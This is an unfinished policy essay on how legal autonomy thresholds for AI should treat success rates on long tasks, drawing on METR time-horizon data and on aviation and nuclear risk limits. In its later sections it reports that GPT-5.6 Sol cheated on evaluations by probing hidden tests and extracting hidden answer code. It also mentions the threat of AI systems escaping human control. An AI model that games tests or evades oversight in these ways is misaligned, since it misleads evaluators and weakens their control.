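# Whether low-reliability success on long tasks should count toward legal autonomy thresholds

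## How success on long tasks is measured, and why a law must choose a success rate

An autonomy threshold is a legal line based on what an AI system can do without supervision. Above the line, duties, licensing or an outright ban apply. One way to draw the line is by the length of the tasks a system completes on its own, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. Researchers already measure AI systems this way. A system's success rate (the share of single attempts at a task that succeed) falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a rule about task length is incomplete unless it specifies a success rate.

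Suppose a statute requires a licence for any system "capable of completing week-long tasks autonomously". A developer runs its new model 100 times on a software project that would take a competent engineer 40 working hours. Ninety-seven runs end in broken code or an abandoned job, and three produce the finished project without human help. The statute does not say how often a system must succeed to count as "capable", so the developer's lawyer can point to the 97% failure rate and the regulator can point to the three successes.

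### From task lengths to a curve

The best-known measurements of AI success on long tasks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system's 50% horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% and 1% horizons are defined the same way.

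Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each one was completed successfully. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, ranging from spotting the shell script in a list of four file names (3 seconds) to making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (8 hours). The current suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

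METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.

METR then places the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its step-by-step work, and starts six independent runs on each task (eight in the original paper), according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run has a time limit and a cap on how much text the model may process, and counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cases where the model gamed the scoring. Six runs are very few for measuring rare success. A system with a true success rate of 3% on a task would fail all six about 83% of the time. METR gets usable estimates only because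 it pools results over many tasks.

The pooling happens in the last step, where METR fits one logistic curve per model, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down towards zero on very long ones. Two numbers fix the curve. One is h, the 50% horizon. The other is the slope b, which sets how fast success falls away as tasks lengthen. For a task of length t:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

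Solving for the length at which the success rate equals some chosen p gives the formula that METR published in a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At p = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than h. At 1%, the bracket is 99, so the horizon is much longer than h.

The formula shows how much hangs on p in the licensing case. In the 2025 paper 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. Take a system with that typical slope and a 3% success rate on 40-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon works out at about 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at between 8 and 9 minutes. Nothing about the system changes between those figures. (The calculation trusts the logistic shape a long way from the middle of the curve, which is a lot to ask of it.)

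### What the hours mean

A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a person. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a system can run for 12 hours without help. According to METR, AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A statute covering systems "operating unsupervised for a week" would therefore regulate running time rather than difficulty, and a fast system could do a week's human work in an afternoon without coming near the limit.

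The hours are also a rather imprecise unit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The rate at which horizons double barely changed, but individual horizons changed considerably. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The hours are also not evenly spaced as a scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible model and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The uncertainty in individual horizons is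 the bigger problem for a regulator, because a law would apply to particular models rather than to the trend.

### How far apart the cutoffs are

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A law with a threshold of one working day would cover the model if it used the 50% horizon, but not if it used the 80% horizon, which is far below the threshold. The two horizons imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.6, which gives a success rate of around one in three on 40-hour tasks, although METR has no tasks that long to check this against.

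The 12-hour figure is uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the number literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks that could establish an upper limit on its ability. The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks, and the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR dropped those whose text is public. Even so, raising the cutoff from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of ten, nearly the ratio between the two ends of the confidence interval.

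METR lists the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model added to its chart in May 2026, only as "at least 16 hours", because it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on that suite. At 80%, the model stands at about 4 hours on METR's chart, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website. The essay's main criticism concerns the tasks. From data that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work, it derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These are different tasks, and the times may reflect people who know the work well, so the figures do not show that METR measured its own suite wrongly. They do show that a statute requiring 80% success must also specify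 the tasks to which that rate applies.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of evaluations that METR published in November 2026. The round includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A success rate on tasks that a program can mark may be a poor guide to how models perform on tasks that require judgment, whatever the cutoff.

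### Why METR reports 50%

The case for 50% as the headline success rate is statistical. It is the midpoint of the logistic curve, and METR's method borrows from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that places a test-taker's ability at the difficulty where success and failure are equally likely. A modest number of tasks also gives the most precise estimate at 50%. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 50% horizons fell by at most 35%, while the 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99%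 horizon would be measured as zero.

The same author describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". METR reads both horizons off one two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. A model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens to fit the new successes. Improvement on short tasks can likewise lower the 50% horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, a strict improvement, and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If a law had set its threshold at a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the developer could have dropped below it by making the model more reliable on easy tasks.

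None of this makes 50% a bad choice for METR, which was mainly interested in the trend over several years, but it is not a legal threshold or a finding about safety. The author's note for METR warns against treating it as permission to delegate, because some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Kwa and colleagues, however, could not rule out that a system with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would be able to cause catastrophic harm. A 50% threshold may therefore be far too low for an employer and too high for someone worried about misuse.

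### One success or an unbroken run

Two further measures put this difference into numbers. Both start from the success rate on a single attempt and ask what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If every attempt has the same chance p, and the attempts are independent (real tasks often break this assumption, since a model may solve one task every time and another never), then:

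pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a success rate of 30% and eight attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (pass@8) is 94%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.007%. Pass@8 is the relevant measure for someone looking for a single software flaw, who can discard the failed attempts. A company that needs the system to handle eight customers' accounts without ruining any should use pass^8.

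On the same assumption, the system with three successes in 100 would have about a 95% chance of finishing the week-long project at least once in another 100 attempts. Its chance of succeeding on both of just two attempts would be below one in a thousand, so the lawyer and the regulator were in effect quoting different statistics.

A legislator has four main options. A 50% or 80% cutoff would count a system as capable of week-long work only if it succeeds at such tasks half the time, or four times in five, so the law would not cover the system with three successes. A rule that counts any demonstrated success would cover that system once it finished its first project, however many failures came before. A rule with a budget of attempts would cover it only if it is likely enough to succeed within a fixed number of tries or a fixed sum of money. The fourth option is to consider long tasks at which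 success is rare but not zero, and to set the threshold using something like the 1% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 1% of the time. For this system, that horizon is beyond 40 hours.

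## The case for a 50% or 80% cutoff

In ordinary speech, a worker is autonomous if a manager can hand over a job and come back later for the result. A system that fails at 97 out of 100 week-long projects does not fit that description, because someone has to check all 100 results to find the three that work. Supporters of a 50% or 80% cutoff want the law to use "autonomous" in this sense. They can add that employers will replace workers with a system only when it succeeds dependably, and that a regulator can enforce a limit only if somebody can measure it.

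This position combines claims from different sources. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that regulation should depend on how far AI agents operate autonomously. Existing rules often use the scale of computation as a proxy for danger, which he considers inadequate for agents whose abilities come mainly from the computation they do while working on a problem. Regulators would still need a numerical measure of autonomy, and the Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* offers METR's 50% horizon as one.

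### The cost of checking

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues on METR's own software shows how checking reduces the benefit of an unreliable system. They gave AI agents six real jobs from an internal code repository and asked the staff who maintained the code to judge the results, which took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. At that rate, each usable result requires 7 minutes of checking if half the attempts are usable, and almost two hours if only 3% are. Three of the six jobs took the maintainers 5 minutes to do themselves, though the comparison is rough because easier jobs were also quicker to check. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human verification, not computing, is the main cost of using agents for complex tasks.

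Checking also limits how much a system can speed up work. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR considered whether such models could speed up AI research tenfold. It concluded that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. If so, even a system that writes code instantly could not make the work ten times faster unless people stopped checking most of what it produces.

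Some jobs require more reliability than others. When a time-horizon author called for success rates of 98% or more in his note for METR, he was writing about jobs where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. He also warned that doubling a system's horizon does not double the work it takes over. The system may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

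Experience supports him. In early 2025, when the best 50% horizons were about an hour, METR's trial with experienced open-source developers found little or no gain in productivity from AI tools, even on short tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used horizons to explain why models with superhuman benchmark scores did not seem robustly helpful in people's daily work. The trial shows that a one-hour horizon at 50% did not mean that people could hand over an hour's work, though the tools have improved so much since then that it is no guide to what they can do now.

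However, a system with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent would reliably complete could delegate those without supervision, even though its overall success rate at that length was only about half. The usefulness argument therefore works best where nobody can predict which tasks will fail.

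### Why stop at 80%?

A 50% cutoff looks too low if the work has to be dependable. Marcus made this complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR put Claude Mythos Preview on its chart and alarmed commentators declared that the model had broken it. "A graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance," he wrote. He called the 50% level arbitrary and pointed out that METR's tasks still left plenty of headroom at 80% success, and more at 95%.

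Marcus was arguing against panic, not proposing a law. The claim that autonomous commercial use needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9% comes from a reader's comment under the essay, not from Marcus, and the reader gives no evidence for the range. The same reader thinks 50% is already transformative for developers who check every result and throw away the failures.

A legislator who fully accepted Marcus's criticism would set the cutoff at 95% or 99%, which is beyond what METR can yet measure with confidence. A 99% horizon would also need very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and to time reliably. So the usefulness argument favors a higher cutoff, but measurement limits it to around 80%. That figure has no special connection with unsupervised work, and a contractor who failed at one job in five would not keep many clients.

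The measurement argument originally favoured a 50% cutoff, but for the strongest models it no longer clearly does. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is too long for METR to measure reliably, while its 80% horizon is well within the range of the tasks. Marcus's point about headroom is in effect an argument for an 80% legal cutoff.

The 50% and 80% horizons, however, have known biases in opposite directions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined errors in the human completion times. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably somewhat shorter than they look, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the best models' 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is lowered more by tasks that are harder than their recorded times suggest, because a model that fails them seems to fail at easy work. One rough correction would cut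 the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60% or a rise of anywhere from zero to 50%.

Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite. The new estimates differed somewhat from the old ones but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. Differences of that size are tolerable in research, but a developer whose model sat just below a legal limit would want to know which version of the suite the statute meant.

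### The delay between the two cutoffs

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. Both cutoffs would therefore register progress at about the same speed. But the 80% horizon is several times shorter, so a limit of, say, 8 hours would take effect later under an 80% rule. The delay is easy to work out:

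delay = log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon) × doubling time

For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten, or 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every 4 months, as METR's more recent trend suggests, the delay is about 13 months. If they double every 7 months, as in the older trend, it is 23 months. The fivefold ratio more typical of the 2025 paper gives 2.3 doublings, or 9 months on the faster trend and 16 on the slower.

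Opus 4.6 would have exceeded an 8-hour limit at a 50% cutoff on the day of its release in February 2026. Its 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 2.8 doublings short of 8 hours, and the trend suggests that models would close that gap in early 2027. Progress was faster than the trend, and by May METR's chart showed Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, only one doubling short. Legislators can use a trend line to estimate roughly how large the gap between the two cutoffs will be in an average year, but a single release can close much of it.

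The ratio is also less certain than it appears. When METR tried alternative curves, the largest changes were a 35% reduction in the 50% horizon and a doubling of the 80% horizon. If both applied to Opus 4.6, the gap would shrink from tenfold to a little over threefold, and the delay would shrink from 13 months to 7.

A legislator can offset any of these delays by changing the number of hours. If models' 50% time horizons are ten times their 80% horizons, a limit of 8 hours at 80% covers the same models as a limit of 80 hours at 50%. If they are five times as long, the equivalent limit is 40 hours at 50%. Much of the argument over 50% or 80% is therefore about the length limit, and it makes little sense for a legislature to settle one before the other.

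### Measuring against people

A fixed success rate can also be an unfair test of autonomy, because people fail too. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, cites a benchmark of simple computer tasks on which people score about 73% and take a median of less than two minutes. Under an 80% cutoff, those people would not count as capable of using a computer unsupervised for two minutes.

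One proposed alternative is to compare a system with skilled people at each task length. Both have a success curve, and the system's horizon is the length at which the curves cross. Below that length the system is the more reliable of the two, and above it people are. In the notation of METR's logistic curve, with h and b for the system's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B for the human ones, the crossing point t satisfies:

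log t = (b log h − B log H) / (b − B)

METR had already measured how human success rates change with task length. Its contractors had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, shorter than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they overtook GPT-5 at about four and a half hours and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a little over seven. Claude Opus 4.5's curve had almost the same slope as the human one. Because the crossing point is calculated by dividing by the difference between the two slopes, it came out at 444 billion minutes, or roughly 845,000 years.

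Nobody takes that figure literally, and the quality of the human data makes it even harder to use. METR paid its contractors bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing them quickly, which gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to something that paid better. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured human horizon artificially low; they would have expected about 8 hours, the time they were willing to pay for. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers.

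The result depends heavily on how well the people perform. On METR's fitted curve, the contractors succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would drop from 845,000 years to 36 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would rank slightly higher at 39 minutes. A statute would also have to specify which people to use, since the maintainers in METR's code experiment worked 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors on the same jobs.

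For questions about jobs, comparing a system with a person is probably better in principle than using a fixed percentage, because that is the choice an employer makes. The comparison would need far better human data to serve as a legal limit. A regulator could collect such data by paying people for correct results and giving them enough time, but this would be slow and expensive for week-long tasks.

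### Dangerous systems that usually fail

The arguments so far start from what an employer needs. Someone who wants to cause harm may need much less, and the main objection to a 50% or 80% cutoff is that it can leave such a person's tools unregulated. Take a law that applies to systems with an 80% horizon of 8 hours or more, and a model that falls just short of it. If its 50% horizon is five times longer, the model finishes half of all 40-hour projects. If the ratio is ten, it finishes about 60% of them. The law treats it as incapable of a day's autonomous work, while anyone who can discard the failures has a system that does a week's work every couple of tries. A 50% cutoff narrows the gap, but a model just under a 40-hour limit at 50% would still complete nearly half of its week-long projects. (Some harms do need sustained reliability, such as keeping a system running for months without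 detection, and for those the cutoffs fit better.)

Supporters have a good reply. They can keep the 50% measure and lower the number of hours. A system that succeeds half the time on short tasks will succeed occasionally on much longer ones, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The regulator then works with the part of the curve that it can measure and never has to observe rare successes directly. The logistic formula gives the limit needed to keep success on 40-hour tasks below a chosen rate:

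| Highest acceptable success rate on 40-hour tasks | 50% limit if the 50% horizon is 5 times the 80% horizon | 50% limit if it is 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 hours 7 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 3% | 42 minutes | 7 to 8 minutes |
| 1% | 12 minutes | just over 1 minute |

The reply works only if the regulator knows which column applies. With a 10% target, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, would be within the limit in the first column but well over it in the second. The uncertainty grows from a factor of three at 10% to a factor of ten at the stricter 1% target. The table is also valid only if the logistic shape holds for rare successes.

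In METR's published figures, the measured ratios range from about 3.5 for GPT-3.5 to more than 10 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this variation is probably noise. METR tested this by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting curves to the rest, and predicting results on the omitted family. A single slope shared by all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. That is the strongest evidence for the reply, because a shared slope would mean that one column of the table applies to every model.

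Models may stop sharing a common slope once a law depends on it. When METR rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every short task, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon fell from about ten to less than five, though its results on long tasks were unchanged. Developers who had to stay under a legal limit would have a reason to look for training methods that change the slope in their favour, so a common slope among models built without such a limit is weak evidence about models built to meet one.

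METR has used a 50% horizon to judge danger, but only for some harms. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months and got a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable extrapolations stayed below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the two dangers it was assessing: a tenfold acceleration of AI research, and AI systems that acquire resources and keep themselves running outside human control. METR expected both to require robust performance, so it was reassuring that a system would probably fail at 20-hour tasks. It did not assess misuse or help with chemical and biological weapons. A success rate below 50% on 20-hour tasks is much less reassuring when a misuser can try again, because the system might still succeed 40% of the time.

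## The case for counting any demonstrated success

A 40% success rate is almost as useful to a misuser as 50%, and a cutoff of 10% or 1% would only create the same problem at a lower rate. A law could avoid this by counting any demonstrated success instead of setting a percentage. A developer whose model finished three of 100 week-long projects could not then cite the 97 failures to argue that the model falls below the threshold.

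Supporters argue that if a model finishes a 40-hour software project even once, then that model, with those tools, has all the abilities the project requires. Failures on other attempts show only how often those abilities come together. Similarly, a high jumper who clears two metres once in 100 attempts can jump two metres, even though she usually fails. This is also the most natural sense of "can" in a bill that restricts what a system can do. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the success, because a week-long project requires far more correct decisions than anyone could guess, unlike a single multiple-choice question.

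A low success rate can also yield many successes, because users rather than regulators decide how often to try. At 1%, 1,000 attempts produce ten successes on average. If the attempts are independent, which in practice they may not be, the chance of getting none is about one in 23,000, and even at 0.1% a first success becomes more likely than not after 693 attempts. The attempts can also be spread across many people. If 10,000 people each try once at 0.1%, about ten of them succeed.

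Finally, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so a small probability of a very large loss can outweigh a high probability of a small one. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. For an irreversible catastrophe, expected cost may even understate the risk, because averages are most useful to someone who will face the same gamble many times and can make up the losses.

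However, the argument from severity applies only to tasks whose completion would be dangerous, and a legislator who relies on it has to name those tasks. A finished trading tool, for example, endangers nobody, regardless of how often a model produces one.

### Rare events in aviation and nuclear law

Regulators already limit events that almost never happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits more serious failures less often. Under its guidance on certifying large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical distress should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The figure is once in 10 million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, and once in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft. These numbers are guidance,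 but the regulation itself requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

Nuclear regulators use yearly figures. Canada's regulator, the CNSC, requires the combined frequency of all event sequences that could seriously damage a reactor's core to be below one in 100,000 per reactor year. The limit is one in a million for a radioactive release large enough to force long-term relocation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a looser figure for core damage, one in 10,000, and only as a subsidiary goal. In 1996 its advisers asked it to make the figure a fundamental safety goal, and its staff recommended putting off the decision.

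Next to these limits a 1% success rate looks enormous, since it is ten million times one in a billion. But the units are different. The aviation and nuclear figures give the probability of harm per hour or per year of operation, whereas a success rate is the probability that one attempt at a task works. Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers:

expected catastrophes per year = attempts per year × success rate × chance that a success leads to catastrophe

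The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar with medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients use the device.

Suppose a legislature borrowed the Canadian limit of one in a million per year. If malicious users make 1,000 attempts a year and one success in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, the highest acceptable success rate is one in a million. If they make ten attempts a year and one success in a million leads to catastrophe, it is 10%. The nuclear approach can therefore justify a limit far below any that METR could measure, or one high enough to ignore rare successes. It does not justify counting any demonstrated success, because that rule disregards the number of attempts and the share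 of successes that lead to catastrophe. Reactor cores have melted in the past, but regulators still license reactors because they judge another meltdown sufficiently unlikely.

The borrowed limit would also need to be divided among the ways an AI system could fail. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from a broader aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all aircraft systems, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

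Supporters have better precedents in rules that do not depend on probability. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls such rules deterministic, in contrast to risk-informed rules, which consider how likely an event is. Aviation has both kinds. Besides the one-in-a-billion figure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer cannot normally meet this requirement by calculating that the failure is very rare, because the FAA generally considers the analysis too uncertain to rely on alone. It makes exceptions, for instance when it agrees that a failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen.

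European law on chemical sites is another example. The companion website to the book *What Should Governments Do?* describes how duties under the Seveso III Directive apply automatically once a site holds a certain quantity of a hazardous substance, whatever the operator's record. International bans on chemical and biological weapons go further, and Jackson and colleagues place them in a tradition that regards some risks as intolerable and prohibits them outright. A rule that counts any demonstrated success is more like these laws than like a limit on core damage.

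### Whether likelihood should count

The main objection in the literature to counting any demonstrated success is that it ignores the likelihood of harm. Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do. They criticise AI companies for setting capability thresholds by asking mostly whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm. Such thresholds can be too restrictive, because malicious people may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

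The best reply is in the same paper, where Koessler and colleagues admit that estimating risk from AI is extremely hard because there are few past incidents to learn from, and that companies can exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. For now, they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and using risk thresholds to help set them. A demonstrated success is much easier to establish than a probability of catastrophe. But under their compromise, someone must still decide how often a system has to succeed before it counts as having the capability.

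Whether to count any demonstrated success depends partly on what the law requires once a system crosses the threshold. Counting any success will produce many false alarms. These matter little if the result is a notice to the regulator or further testing, both of which Koessler and colleagues suggest as responses to crossing a risk threshold. If the result is a ban, a false alarm could keep a useful and fairly harmless system off the market. The case for counting any success is therefore much stronger for reporting duties than for bans.

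Copying a number from another industry would not settle the matter either, because those numbers vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations are replacing nuclear-era risk limits with weaker ones of their own, when elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk the public accepts. Their demand for high reliability does not carry over to misuse, where harm comes from a system that works, because they are writing about failures of AI in defence and critical infrastructure. Their point about who should legitimately set the limits still applies, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk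 thresholds.

Current practice falls short of what either side proposes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its safety framework never explicitly defined one. That framework's threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to a non-expert who could "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, which leaves out rare success. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that established risk-management methods had still seen comparatively little use in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

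### What a run of failures proves

METR's success curve never reaches zero, so a law that counted any predicted success would cover every language model ever built. With the slope typical of the 2025 paper, even a model with a 50% horizon of one minute has a predicted success rate of about one in 800 on 40-hour projects, which is not a credible figure. The rule therefore has to count only observed success. This is an advantage over the cutoffs, because a regulator who has seen a model finish a project does not need to trust the shape of a curve.

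The difficulty comes when nobody has seen one. If a system's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 later attempts |
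|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 3,900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

Six runs per task are enough for METR's pooled estimates, but six failures on a dangerous task would be almost no evidence that a system could not do it.

If any demonstrated success counted, the legal result would depend on how many times the developer ran the test. Two developers could have identical models that succeed on 0.5% of attempts at a project. One that runs the project ten times has a 5% chance of seeing a success, while one that runs it 1,000 times has a 99% chance. The more careful developer is much more likely to face licensing duties, which gives both a reason to test less.

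A statute could remove that incentive by fixing the number of runs and requiring an independent tester to do them. With 300 runs, a system that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a system that succeeds 0.1% of the time would have a 26% chance. But the legislature would need a reason for choosing 300. The statute could also count successes that users report after release, which would reduce the benefit of testing too little, but that evidence would come too late for the worst harms.

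### False successes

A recorded pass may also be misleading because the task was easier than its recorded length suggests, the scoring program was faulty, or the model cheated.

Much can depend on cheating, as METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

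METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave the model a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

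Those estimates at least draw on many runs, whereas if any success counts, a single misjudged run can decide a system's legal status. More runs make such an error more likely, just as more attempts give a patient misuser a better chance of a real success. Suppose that one in 1,000 failed runs is wrongly scored as a pass. A tester who makes 300 runs of a task that the system cannot do then has a 26% chance of recording a false success. If one in 100 is wrongly scored, the chance is 95%.

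Reviewers also cannot disregard all cheating. A model that passes by reading hidden tests has not shown that it can do the project, because those tests exist only in an evaluation (although a regulator concerned with hacking might want to know that the model gained access to them). But a strategy that the task forbids may still work for a criminal, who would let the model use it. Reviewers have to look at each pass and judge whether the same method would work outside the test.

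The natural fix is to count only successes that people have inspected and the system has repeated. If successes are rare, there are few to inspect, though each may be long. The inspectors would need more independence than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review, but it warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

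A system with a 1% success rate needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 630 for the same chance of at least three. Repeated successes should come from different projects, since a model that repeats one project may only have memorised the solution.

Requiring three successes in 300 runs, rather than one, would miss the rarest successes. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of producing at least one success in 300 runs, but only a 0.4% chance of producing at least three. If 10,000 users each tried once after release, they would still get about ten successes in total. The requirement would also weaken much of the rationale for counting any demonstrated success, because it is close to setting a 1% cutoff.

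A legislator could reduce the harm from a repetition requirement by applying it only before release, when delay means little more than further testing. Once the public has the system, a dangerous success may do real harm, and waiting for two more would be hard to justify.

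## The case for counting success within a budget of attempts

A rule that requires one success in 300 runs, or three, needs a reason for choosing 300. Supporters of a budget rule base the number of runs on the resources of the people the law is meant to guard against. A system counts as capable if someone with realistic means could afford to keep trying until it succeeded once, and otherwise it does not. The statute would set its threshold on either pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

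### Estimating pass@k

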